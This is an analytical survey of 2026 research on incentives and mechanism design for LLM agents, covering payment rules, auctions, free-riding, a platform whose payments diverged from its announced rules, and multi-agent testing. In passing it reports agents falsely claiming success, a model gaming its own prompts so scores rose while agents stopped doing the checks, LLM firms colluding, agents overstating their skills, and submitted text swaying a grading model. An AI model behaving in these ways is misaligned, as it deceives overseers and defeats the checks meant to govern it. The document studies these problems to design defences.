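Just mentioning a reward seems to do little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gave a small DeepSeek model 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time that suited everyone. The model succeeded at 90% of them with an ordinary prompt and 87% when the prompt added that its "bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The difference could easily be chance. Su then sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowed a second attempt after any failure.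 Success rose to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

Su concludes that allocating resources improves agents' performance but motivational language does not. However, the agents had not earned those resources by doing good work. A better model with a second attempt should do better whether or not it responds to incentives.

Models can respond strongly when they know exactly what each choice pays. In a game from Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question. Alternatively, it can pay a fee k to discover which option is unsafe for a teammate. In the simplest version, this always leads to a team reward of 1 point, of which the agent keeps a share α. Helping is therefore in its own interest when

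α > 0.35 + k.

An agent that keeps 40% of the reward loses by helping when the fee is 0.10, although the team gains. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 5 percentage points below the threshold and always helped when it was 5 above. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, made the same switch with one exception in 810 decisions. Fable 5 helped 98% of the time when helping lowered its own score, even though it could identify which choice earned more points.

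That generosity was not reliable. In the full game, where agents also had to pass on warnings and act on them, Fable 5 looked up the unsafe option only 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee. Malenfant's payoffs created the conflict in these experiments, and a company could instead give every agent the team's goal. But if it scores its agents separately, it should expect some of them to maximise their own scores.

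### When the company rents the model

A company may control every agent in its team and still rent the models from a vendor with its own interests. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to spend. The client sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share α of its value. If the agent uses model m, it spends tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns, which gives a quality of

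q = M(1 − τ/α),

where M is the best quality the model can reach and τ is the smallest share at which using it pays.

Suppose M is 60 for a weak model and 90 for a strong one, while τ is 5% for the weak model and 10% for the strong one. If the client pays the agent a 40% share, the agent still earns more with the weak model and delivers a quality of 52.5. At 42%, the agent switches to the strong model and quality rises to about 69. The client then keeps 39.8 instead of 31.5, even though it pays a larger share. With the weak model, the client could keep at most about 36, by paying 22%.

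Vendors more often charge by the token or by subscription. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out that charging by the token can reward wordiness, while a subscription can reward skimping on quality. Their example is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as preliminary evidence that agents share their providers' interest in saving money. However, the changes were also meant to make answers faster, which many users want.

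### Agents that describe their own skills

Under A2A, the supervisor can assign a task based on the skills listed on Agent Cards. If a department's budget depends on how much work its agent gets, the department has a reason to exaggerate that agent's skills, which leads to adverse selection.

Suppose a job is worth 100 if it succeeds. Department A's agent succeeds 80% of the time and uses computing worth 20, for an average gain of 60. Department B's agent succeeds 60% of the time and uses computing worth 10, for an average gain of 50. If the supervisor believes every agent's card, B can win the job by claiming a 100% success rate.

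A variant of the second-price auction prevents this. The job goes to the department that promises the largest average gain. The winner pays its own computing costs plus the gain that its rival promised. It receives 100 if its agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. If both are honest, A wins and keeps 60 − 50 = 10 on average. If B claims 100%, it wins but must pay 60, so it loses 10 on average. Like the ordinary second-price auction, this one is strategy-proof. Since the winner receives the full value of a success, it also has a reason to make its agent careful.

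Most of the 2026 work on this problem concerns separate companies. *IEMAS* (2026) warns that agents may misreport their capabilities and proposes an auction that matches requests to agents. The auction in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) is strategy-proof, but the providers report only their costs, so the program assigning the work must itself determine which providers are good enough.

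Inside one company, testing the agents is probably the best approach. The company can give both agents 100 old tasks with known answers, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will almost always beat one that succeeds 60% of the time. The company then doesn't have to trust the agents' cards, and the test also catches agents whose developers overrate them in good faith. But tests are less useful when tasks are new or their results are hard to judge. They also fail if a model behaves well only until the company trusts it, a problem that Rauba and colleagues classify as adverse selection.

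### Free-riding in a group of models

When several agents contribute to one answer, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose three agents share a team reward equally, and a unit of effort takes 1 from an agent's own payoff and adds 2 to the reward. The agent gets back only 2/3, so it does best to contribute nothing, even though each agent would gain 1 if all three contributed a unit.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward to prevent this. Their models work one after another, and the last one's answer is the team's answer. Agent i receives

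Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·1(C < B) + γ(cᵢ/B)C,

where ℓᵢ is its cost, n the number of agents, C the score of the final answer and cᵢ the score of the agent's own contribution. The second term is an equal share of the team's reward. The third is a penalty P that applies if the final score is below a threshold B, and the last is a bonus that grows with both the agent's score and the team's.

They prove that, with suitable values of ρ, γ and P, all agents contribute and the task succeeds in the only equilibrium where agents act rationally at every step. But one condition is that an equal share of one more point of team score must be worth more than any agent's cost of producing that point. The earlier example fails this condition, because 2/3 is less than 1. When the condition holds, the last agent would contribute even without the bonus. The bonus matters for earlier agents, whose work affects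 the final answer only indirectly.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2-1.7B) and with three copies of Qwen3-8B. They used the reward to train a controller for each model, which adjusts how the model generates its answer. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Team and what each model sees | MMLU, without | MMLU, with | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with |
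|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, previous answer | 72% | 78% | 79% | 93% |
| Different models, all earlier answers | 71% | 72% | 77% | 96% |
| Three copies, previous answer | 71% | 78% | 77% | 94% |
| Three copies, all earlier answers | 68% | 80% | 74% | 95% |

The gains in maths are large, but a single Qwen3-8B already got 89% to 92% of these problems right, depending on the prompt. Adding two more copies without the mechanism lowered accuracy, so much of the mechanism's benefit came from reversing that loss. The order of the models also mattered, since the trained teams scored only 61% to 72% in maths when the weakest model gave the final answer.

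It isn't clear that free-riding caused the damage. The comparison is between the whole mechanism and none of it, so training the controllers on the team's score alone might have worked as well. An owner could also give every agent the full team reward instead of a third of it. In the earlier example, an agent would then get 2 for an effort that lowers its payoff by 1, and would contribute. The owner can do this because a training signal doesn't have to balance a budget, whereas a company can't afford to pay each of three workers the full reward.

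### How many agents to use

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how a designer should choose the size of a team as well as its rewards. Each of n identical agents chooses an effort, and the designer sees only the total, plus random error. The error's variance is G(n)σ², where G grows faster than in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b times the measured total, and dislikes risk to a degree r. If a unit of effort is worth q to the designer and c measures how expensive effort is, the best reward for a given team size is

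b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

For a team of fixed size, a noisier measure therefore calls for weaker rewards. But if the designer can also change the team's size, and G(n) is a power function such as n², the best reward stays the same and only the size changes. With n², the best b is always q/2, and if σ² doubles, the best team shrinks from ten agents to about seven. The result also holds when a self-interested AI supervisor does the measuring, and a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile.

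The model is purely theoretical and depends heavily on the agents' risk aversion. Ray suggests that an agent might avoid risk because a low payoff would exhaust its budget and shut it down, but a company can prevent that by topping up the budget. If r is zero, the best reward is simply q, and nothing in the model limits the size of the team. A real company would more likely limit team size because of computing costs and the difficulty of combining many answers.

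### Why an owner may not need incentives

Owners of AI agents have powers that employers lack. Mechanism design takes the participants' preferences as given, but an owner can rewrite an agent's goal or retrain it. The owner can also read the agent's logs, replace it with a copy of a better one, or replay a task with one decision changed to see what difference it made. If a team with such an owner still fails, the most likely explanation may be that a prompt left something out, a file didn't reach the right agent, or two agents did the same work, none of which a bonus would fix.

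Some evidence supports this view. In Su's experiment, agents falsely reported success in at most 1.7% of runs, even when the prompt gave them a reason to, though the tasks were short and easy to check. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments on dividing a budget among the agents in a project. The work was better when an ordinary algorithm divided the budget, using a model's estimates of how much each task would benefit from more money, than when the model divided it directly. Using the algorithm solved a coordination problem without changing the agents' incentives.

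Rauba and colleagues reply that an owner can't observe everything, because monitoring is expensive and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that capable agents may work too fast and on too large a scale to monitor cheaply. But an owner doesn't have to read every log. If an agent gains 10 points on a task by being careless, the owner can remove that gain by checking one task in ten and deducting more than 100 points for carelessness. This works only if the log shows whether the agent was careful, and the log of a business decision, for example, may not. The reply is therefore strongest for work that is hard to judge even with full records.

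They also argue that LLM agents fit the economic model better than people do, because developers train them to optimise an objective. This is less convincing, because the bidders that shaded their bids under every payment rule had been trained this way too.

Their best reply to the point that owners can retrain their agents is that reward signals have not stopped models from developing unwanted goals. Malenfant's results show a related difficulty. Training on examples raised one small model's team success from 1% to 65%. But when Muse Spark 1.1 revised its own prompts to improve its score, team success rose from 22% to 100% while the agents almost stopped looking up the unsafe option, because they had learned that it was always the one that looked most attractive. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, so an owner who saw only the earlier results would have wrongly thought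 the problem solved.

Malenfant's remedy was to replay each case, changing which options were unsafe, and to give credit for looking up an option only if doing so improved the result in every replay. Only someone who controls the agents can do this, so the remedy supports relying on the owner's powers, provided the owner rewards the right thing.

Unwanted goals are also a problem for mechanism design, because a reward of 30 works only if the agent wants it. Rauba and colleagues' other proposal, restricting what agents can do, is more promising here because it doesn't depend on their goals. For example, an agent without permission to send payments can't misuse them.

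A company can test whether it has an incentive problem by changing an agent's reward while keeping the agent's model, information and task the same. If the agent then works differently, incentives matter. If it improves only when it gets a missing file or a clearer instruction, the company should provide that first.

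## Making the deployed system follow its stated rules

A company that has designed a sound reward must still ensure that the running system gives it as described. The code may differ from the description, perhaps because someone updated only one of them, in which case agents learn from the reward the code gives. If a language model interprets the rules, participants can also try to influence its interpretation through what they write.

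Suppose a marketplace promises delivery agents $5 for each parcel that arrives on time, but a bug pays them for late parcels too. An agent that goes by the description will hurry, but one that goes by its past payments won't. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, either describing each gamble (for example, as a 70% chance of $100) or listing its past results. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose similarly in both cases, usually taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often chose differently depending on how the gambles were presented.

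Some agents can also work out hidden rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) puts agents in games with unfamiliar rules, and in one game successful agents wrote programs to infer the rules and check their predictions. But agents were more likely than people to repeat a strategy that worked fairly well. After a worse round, agents set a new personal best in the next round 22% of the time, compared with 33% for college students. So when a system's code differs from its description, some agents may exploit the difference while others never notice it.

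### The tenfold reward on AITRAP

AITRAP, a platform that opened in October 2026, lets outsiders compare its published rules with its payments. Each of its 22 accounts runs a different language model. The agents earn credits by adding reasoning steps to one another's work, and they produced about 96,000 steps in nine days. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) compares what the platform announced with what it paid. The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created and runs the platform.

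On October 21, AITRAP announced a "tenfold" reward for continuing a line of reasoning that was already at least four steps deep. The listed reward for such a step was 20 credits, so an agent could expect 200. The code contained a bonus of 180 credits, but with conditions that the announcement left out. An agent could earn it only by being the first to continue another agent's step. The other agent's step had to deepen an argument and be the first such step its author had added at that point. The agent got the bonus only after someone else had continued its own step.

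In the largest problem on the platform, 354 steps met all the conditions for the bonus before the last one. Of these, 301 had no continuation by another agent, and none of them earned the bonus. Of the other 53, 36 earned it. Lei and Lei can't explain why the remaining 17 did not. A step that met the earlier conditions therefore earned an average bonus of 180 × 36/354, or about 18 credits.

The coded rule may well be better than the announced one, because it rewards steps that others want to build on, while the announced rule rewards adding anything to a deep line of reasoning. But the coded rule can't motivate agents that don't know about it, and they can't easily learn it from payments when nine in ten qualifying steps earn nothing extra. It also has a flaw, which is that if an author continued its own step, nobody could later earn the bonus for continuing that step.

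Lei and Lei found the conditions by proposing explanations on a public message board and looking for counterexamples. They first proposed that depth alone triggered the bonus, but a step at depth 8 contradicted this. They then proposed that any continuation was enough, but two steps that their own author had continued ruled this out. They did not discover that a further continuation was required until they examined all 354 candidates.

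The platform's rules page was wrong too. Five days after AITRAP raised the rewards for two other kinds of step to 40 and 50 credits, the page still listed 10 for each. From November 28, observers found a base of 100 credits for every kind of step in the payment records, while the page still listed different amounts.

The agents' activity changed during this period, but the bonus may not have contributed. The four most active accounts had 97.2% of the platform's activity score on October 19 and 49.4% on October 25, although the top ten still had at least 92%. Between those dates, AITRAP cut its top tax rate from 98% to 75%, changed several rewards, and replaced code that made some agents prefer deepening an argument. The shift may therefore reflect how the platform's code directed the agents rather than how they responded to incentives.

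The evidence has other weaknesses. Lei Zhenbing created all four steps that illustrate the bonus, and the data behind the two activity figures is not archived. A breakdown of actions that supposedly covers 200 steps includes a share of 0.2%, which is less than one step. The paper also calls for access to the code to explain the 17 missing bonuses, which is puzzling because its first author runs the platform.

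Still, the finding that payments differed from the announcement is fairly credible. It reflects badly on the platform's creator, who had little reason to invent it, and outsiders can check current payments through a public interface. Lei and Lei's claim about timing is weaker. They stress that one step that later earned the bonus dated from 40 hours before the announcement, but they have no record of when AITRAP paid it, so the bonus may have applied to older steps.

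### When a language model settles the outcome

AITRAP's code could apply a fixed formula, but many agreements depend on questions that a formula can't answer, such as whether a consultant's plan worked. For these, a platform can give a language model the rules and everyone's written reports, and let it decide what happened and who gets paid.

Companies are trying this in prediction markets, where people bet on events and someone must declare the result. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a system from Chainlink Labs was right on 99.7% of sports questions but 84% to 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. On the betting site Polymarket, users can challenge a proposed result by putting up a stake, and holders of a digital token then vote on it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) considers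 using models to assist in these disputes, not to replace the vote.

A model that is usually accurate may still be easy to influence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to move its software to a new system and asks several providers for plans. One model could read the plans, choose a provider, later judge whether the move succeeded, and set the payment. The winning plan is supposed to influence the choice of provider, but if the model can still see the plan when it judges the work, the plan can influence the payment too. A sentence such as "a day of downtime is normal for a move of this size" might persuade the model to count a failure as a success, without any hidden instructions of the kind that fooled some shopping agents.

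Della Penna's remedy separates the steps. A model first turns each plan into a record of claims, sources and promised milestones, leaving out anything meant only to persuade. The platform chooses a provider using all the records. It later grades the winner on evidence that the winner did not write, such as hidden tests, system logs or an outside audit. Finally, a model writes the public explanation from these results without judging the case again.

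Even with a separate prompt for each step, the provider can influence its grade if the grading model sees a summary that the provider wrote. Models also tend to favour text they generated themselves, which could help a provider whose agent runs on the same model as the grading model.

### How much influence a payment rule can tolerate

Della Penna's main result gives a condition under which honest reporting remains an equilibrium even though some influence leaks through:

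γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is the least that an adviser loses in average payment by reporting falsely when it can't influence its grade. D is the most it can gain elsewhere by steering the decision, for instance by winning other business. L is the largest difference that the grade can make to the payment. The leakage ε is the largest difference in the probability of any verdict between the real grading process and one that the adviser can't influence. The factor of 2 appears because leakage can both lower an honest adviser's average payment and raise a dishonest one's, by up to Lε each.

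Suppose a provider gets a bonus of $1,000 if the model judges its work a success, so L is 1,000. A false report would reduce its average payment under independent grading by at least $150 but could bring in $50 of other business. The condition becomes 150 > 50 + 2,000ε, which holds if the leakage is below 5 percentage points. Above that, honesty may still pay, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

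A larger bonus helps only if the leakage is small enough. Multiplying the bonus by ten also multiplies γ and L by ten. With a leakage of 6 points, the larger bonus restores the guarantee, since 1,500 is more than 50 + 1,200. With 8 points, no bonus is large enough, because 2Lε is always greater than γ. The platform could instead grade a random share of cases independently. At the original bonus and a leakage of 8 points, that share would have to be more than 37.5%, and providers must not be able to predict or influence which cases are selected.

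Separate grading also matters when many advisers answer the same question. Suppose each sees a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the platform adopts the majority's answer. If it pays everyone according to that answer, an adviser in a large group loses little by lying, because its report rarely changes the majority. The platform could instead pay each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others. The table shows an adviser's average loss from lying when the payment is between 0 and 1 and the others are honest.

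| Number of advisers | Paid on the shared answer | Paid for agreeing with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 11 | at most 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 31 | at most 0.01 | 0.39 |

But paying for agreement has the same weakness as the inspectors' bonus, because the advisers could also settle on the same answer without looking.

A platform can estimate the leakage by replacing one adviser's report, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the verdicts. Della Penna proves that any mechanism can generate its own reference for this test by grading a report drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance. The leakage measured this way is at most twice what the best possible reference would give. But a finite number of trials gives only a lower bound on the leakage, since an untried report might have more influence. Adding controlled random noise to the grading can guarantee an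 upper bound, but it makes the grades less informative.

Low leakage doesn't make the grades correct. A model that ignored all the evidence would leak nothing, but its γ would also be zero. Della Penna proposed four experiments but ran none, so it's unclear how much current models leak.

### Enforcement by ordinary code

Ordinary software can enforce a rule that can be reduced to numbers, and participants can't talk software out of a penalty. *Institutional AI* compared this approach with a written prohibition in simulated markets where two LLM firms each supplied two products. Telling the firms in their prompts not to divide the market did not reliably reduce collusion. In another version, a program monitored the quantities supplied and responded to suspicious patterns with warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspensions. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of these runs,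 compared with 50% of runs without any rules.

The program published its rules in a file with a digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone edits the file, and recorded each penalty in a log that it could only add to. These features would make a gap like AITRAP's easier to find. However, the program penalised some of the patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder.

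Albayaydh and Zhao use ordinary code to check each message between two negotiating agents before delivering it. When the agents take turns making offers, each offer must include the turn number, the deadline and the share of each good that the sender wants. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, and an agent that ends the talks must give a reason. The program also checks that turn numbers rise by one and that the deadline stays the same. It returns an invalid message to the sender with an error, so that the sender can correct it. If an offer is valid but worse for its sender than the previous one, the program delivers it with a flag, because the agent may have conceded by mistake.

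A checker can also enforce a badly written rule. One of Albayaydh and Zhao's rules requires that, for each good, the shares in the two agents' latest offers add up to at most 100%. Read literally, the rule prevents real counter-offers, because if one agent asks for 70% of a good, the other may ask for no more than 30%.

They tested the program on the task in which two agents divide two goods, with 30 negotiations in each condition:

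| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in free dialogue | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 93.3% |
| Agreement with a fixed format, checked or unchecked | 100% | 100% |
| Standard deviation of efficiency, unchecked | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| Standard deviation of efficiency, checked | 0.083 | 0.058 |

The fixed format helped less than the first row suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao's software counted three of the smaller model's free dialogues as failures, but when they read the three, they found that two had ended in agreement. The software missed these because the agents did not write "ACCEPT" in the expected way. The remaining difference of one or two negotiations in 30 could easily be chance.

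The checks made the smaller model's results much more consistent, but its average efficiency rose only from 76% to 78%. Albayaydh and Zhao say that variation fell with both models, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance, and its average efficiency fell slightly.

In a harder task, three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had to divide five jobs and agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, and that assignment reached only 52% efficiency. All the attempts used a strict message format, so a fixed format doesn't guarantee agreement. Without transcripts, Albayaydh and Zhao could not tell whether the format, the small model or the need for unanimity caused the failures.

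Such checks enforce the form of a message, not the truth of the values in it. If a supplier's agent reports a cost of $9 when the real cost is $6, the message is still valid. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format, bidders first send a coded commitment to their bids. The commitment proves that a bidder did not change its bid later, but not that the bid was honest. One of their two models rarely bid its exact value. A designer still needs a payment rule that rewards honesty, or outside evidence such as an invoice.

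### Comparing a live system with its specification

*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that an audit needs records that cover the whole process, allow each action to be traced to whoever was responsible, and can't be altered unnoticed. It also needs rules precise enough to check. With these in place, an operator can compare a system with its specification as follows:

1. Write each rule as a formula, with every condition, the time when payment is due, and the date when the rule takes effect.
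2. Record every message, decision and payment with its time and the versions of the code and model involved. AITRAP's missing payment times are the reason nobody can tell when its bonus began.
3. Ask someone who has not seen the code to write a program that recalculates every payment from the formula, and investigate each difference. On AITRAP, a calculation based on the announcement would have flagged the 318 candidates that got no bonus.
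4. Submit test cases that change one condition at a time, because ordinary use may never reach some of them. Leave these cases out of any statistics on how agents behave.
5. If a model grades the work, replace one participant's report while keeping everything else fixed, and check whether the change in verdicts is small enough for honesty to pay.
6. Correct the code or the description, tell participants which one changed, and repeat the comparison after every update, including a change of model.

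## Why LLM agents have mostly been tested alone, and how to test them together

A system can pay exactly what its rules promise and still work badly once agents with different owners use it. The usual tests of LLM agents reveal little about this, because they measure one agent at a time. For *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked through leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum in April 2026 and found only two entries on multi-agent systems among hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests). One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The other was a group of financial knowledge tests, which may not really count, since agents can pass a knowledge test without interacting.

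Researchers have similarly criticized the academic literature. Bansal and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that research had "focused mainly on individual agent performance" and on structured interactions in isolated economic tasks. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare current agent systems with older research on multi-agent systems. Their table marks mechanism design as "rarely applied" and negotiation as absent.

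These are judgements from three groups that each had something to promote: a simulated market, a benchmark and a research field. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies test agents alone and how many test agents with conflicting aims. The nearest thing to a count is *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which classified 112 papers, published between 2023 and April 2025, that evaluate LLMs in multi-agent settings. With that many multi-agent studies, "tested alone" describes the leaderboards better than the research.

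La Malfa and colleagues object that the agents in these multi-agent systems often share a single objective, such as accuracy, and that several of the systems amount to a majority vote. Timing also matters in a market, where a seller may win a sale just by answering first. Yet the researchers found only 22 works in which agents act asynchronously, each in its own time, while a public list of papers on LLM agents had more than 1,400 entries. The two numbers come from different searches, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The evidence is stronger that few tests bring together agents with different aims and measure how they all fare.

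### Five possible explanations

The best-documented explanation is that economists and machine-learning researchers work separately. La Malfa and colleagues observe that large companies' agent frameworks cite only machine-learning research. Dignum and Dignum say multi-agent researchers, themselves included, are partly to blame because they have "failed to communicate and leverage their own work". The theory also needed adapting. The organisers of the *NExT-Game* workshop at ICML (2026), a major machine-learning conference, describe a "translation gap" between a theory of equilibria under fully specified rules and agents that keep learning in unfamiliar environments.

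There is also good evidence that early agent frameworks assumed a shared goal. Albayaydh and Zhao note that AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, and others like it aim to complete tasks, and that none was designed for agents whose interests diverge. A supervising program usually assigns the work. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that multi-agent research itself started with teams of cooperating experts and only later broadened to every kind of interaction. For many products, assuming a shared goal was reasonable. A company whose agents process its own invoices gains little from testing how they would bargain with each other.

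As a third condition, Bansal and colleagues document that products put an agent on only one side of the market. OpenAI's Operator browsed websites for shoppers, while Amazon's Rufus answered shoppers' questions for the store, and each was designed on the assumption that the other side had no agent. We can plausibly infer that this shaped research, because a company selling a shopping agent mainly needs to know whether it buys the right thing from an ordinary website.

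The idea that benchmarks need one right answer is also an inference. The standard tests listed in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) mostly measure whether an agent completes a task. In SWE-bench, for example, the agent must fix real software problems, and a grader can check the fix by running the code. But a bargaining agent's score depends on its opponent. The daring model in Mammadli and colleagues' games of Chicken, for instance, does well only if its opponent yields.

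Ranking doesn't require an answer key. Chess ratings come from game results, and Chatbot Arena ranks language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. A ranking is enough in chess because one player's win is the other's loss. But two negotiating agents can both do badly by missing a deal, and a ranking would not show that. Measuring their joint result is harder because it requires knowing what each outcome is worth to everyone.

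The privacy of transaction data is the weakest explanation for why LLM agents have mostly been tested alone. Companies have good reasons to keep bids and negotiations secret, and they may have no record of their customers' true price limits. But researchers can assign those limits themselves, as most experiments on LLM bargaining do, and Bansal and colleagues give other reasons for using synthetic data: control, repeatability and safety. The lack of real data makes it hard to know whether the results apply to real markets, but it doesn't explain why so few people ran the experiments.

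### A tradition older than LLMs

Tests of self-interested programs are much older than LLMs. In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Two players who cooperate gain 1 each, but in any single round each does better by keeping its point. The program that won Axelrod's tournament, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move.

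In the 1990s, computer scientists began to build agents that negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao trace this work to Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, who in 1994 divided negotiations into three kinds. In the first, agents redistribute jobs to save effort, as when two couriers swap parcels. In the second, agents want the world to end up in particular states, which can conflict. In the third, agents differ in how much they value each state, which makes compromises possible.

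In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described formulas for making concessions. One kind sets a buyer's offer in round t of T at

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)(t/T)ᵏ,

where p₀ is its opening offer, p₁ its limit and k its toughness. A buyer that opens at $40 with a limit of $100 offers $55 halfway to the deadline if k is 2, and about $82 if k is 1/2. A researcher could test every kind of opponent by varying a few numbers, which isn't possible with an LLM that writes its own arguments.

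Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen brought mechanism design into computer science around 2000. One problem they studied was how to divide jobs among computers when the owners may lie about how fast their machines are. From 2010, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition pitted researchers' programs against one another, much as Axelrod had done.

LLM versions of these tests became more common from 2023. LLM-Deliberation had models negotiate over several issues in groups of several parties, NegotiationArena covered several types of negotiation, and GTBench added board, card and auction games. Madmon's *Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GLEE as measuring efficiency and fairness as well as each agent's own results. By February 2025 there was enough work for a systematic survey, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025).

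In 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared LLM bids with equilibrium bids, and Liang and Xu did the same for negotiations. These studies make Albayaydh and Zhao's claim too sweeping: they argue that earlier work either tests LLMs without a known optimum or proves theorems without testing LLMs.

The change is visible at EC, the main conference on economics and computation, run by the Association for Computing Machinery's group SIGecom. EC (2024) hosted a workshop on game theory and foundation models, the large models that underlie today's AI systems. EC (2025) hosted its first workshop on information economics and LLMs. In July 2026, according to SIGecom's *Workshops* (2026), two of the ten workshops, "Game Theory and Mechanism Design with Large Language Models" and "Incentive-Based AI Alignment", dealt with incentives for AI.

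Della Penna lists the first workshop's subjects, which include collusion, dividing credit among contributors, and rules that agents can't exploit by entering copies of themselves. One poster was about assigning tasks to agents that describe their own skills in text, the same problem that Agent Cards create.

LLMs also had their own sessions in the main conference, called "LLMs & Economics of AI" (SIGecom, *Main Technical Program*, 2026). Judging by their titles, only one of the eight papers in the first two sessions is mainly about how models behave toward each other, and it is on coordination games. Others use models to simulate or predict people. The field has moved quickly, but agents with conflicting aims are still a small part of it.

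### The best agent alone can be worse for everyone

The agent that does best in single-agent tests may not be the best for a whole market, as a small example shows. Two companies each need one supplier. The better supplier is worth $100 to either company, and the other is worth $40. Each supplier can fill only one order. If both companies choose the same supplier, a coin toss decides which company gets it, and the other gets nothing.

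Model A always identifies the better supplier, while Model B can't tell the suppliers apart and picks at random. Tested alone, A earns $100 and B averages $70, so A would rank above B on a leaderboard. Each cell in the table lists the first company's average gain, then the second's.

| Second company | First: model A | First: model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $50, $50 | $45, $75 |
| Model B | $75, $45 | $52.50, $52.50 |

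Each company does better with A, whatever the other uses. But when both use A, they always want the same supplier, and their total gain is $100. If both used the worse model, it would be $105, because they would want the same supplier only half the time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved a more general result of this kind for tasks such as screening job applicants. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one company, the companies' decisions can be worse overall when they all use it. This can happen without an unexpected shock that makes the shared algorithm fail.

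*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on this loss in a closely related model, where companies that choose selfishly still reach at least half the best achievable welfare. Losing up to half would still matter to a platform. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one shared system can do as well as many separate ones if it combines all their information. More information wouldn't help in the supplier example, because A already knows which supplier is better. But a shared service that handled both orders could help by sending one company to each supplier, for a total of $140.

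Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent LLMs in four games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. Without any added mechanism, all the models always chose the selfish action, with or without extended reasoning. The most effective mechanisms for producing cooperation were contracts that promise payments for certain actions and mediators that act for any player who delegates to them. Repeating the game worked much less well when agents kept changing partners.

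Group size also affects the results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who could give their agents a selfish or a collective attitude, and let the more successful attitude spread. In groups of 64, selfishness took over in all three games and welfare was poor. In groups of four, the collective attitude remained common in two of the games. Some small groups happened to consist entirely of collective agents, and these did well enough for others to copy them. A test with four agents could therefore make a system look much safer than it would be with 64.

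### How to test the whole system

Suppose a platform plans to let companies' agents trade under the split-the-difference rule, and expects buyers' and sellers' price limits to be spread evenly between $0 and $100.

The tester should first measure each party's gain against its principal's true limit, counting any fees and costs of delay, and define welfare as the sum of these gains. Reporting the individual gains alongside welfare shows who bears a loss, even when welfare is as high as possible.

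The next step is to calculate what a good score would be. For limits spread like these, the maximum average gain per pair is $16.67, the best equilibrium without a subsidy yields $14.06, and a fixed price of $50 yields $12.50. If the agents achieve $13.50, they get 81% of the maximum but 96% of the best equilibrium, so better agents could add little in equilibrium. Their score is also only 8% higher than the fixed price yields, which may not justify the expense of running them.

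A score above $14.06 would be a warning, because it would mean that the agents are not in equilibrium and at least one principal could gain by changing its agent's behaviour. In a larger market, software can work out the best allocation in the same way, because the tester has assigned all the values.

The tester can look for such gains by changing one party's strategy while keeping the others fixed. If all the agents are honest, welfare is perfect and each side gains $8.33 on average. But a seller that inflates its asking price by the most profitable amount raises its average gain by a third, to $11.11, so welfare wouldn't stay perfect.

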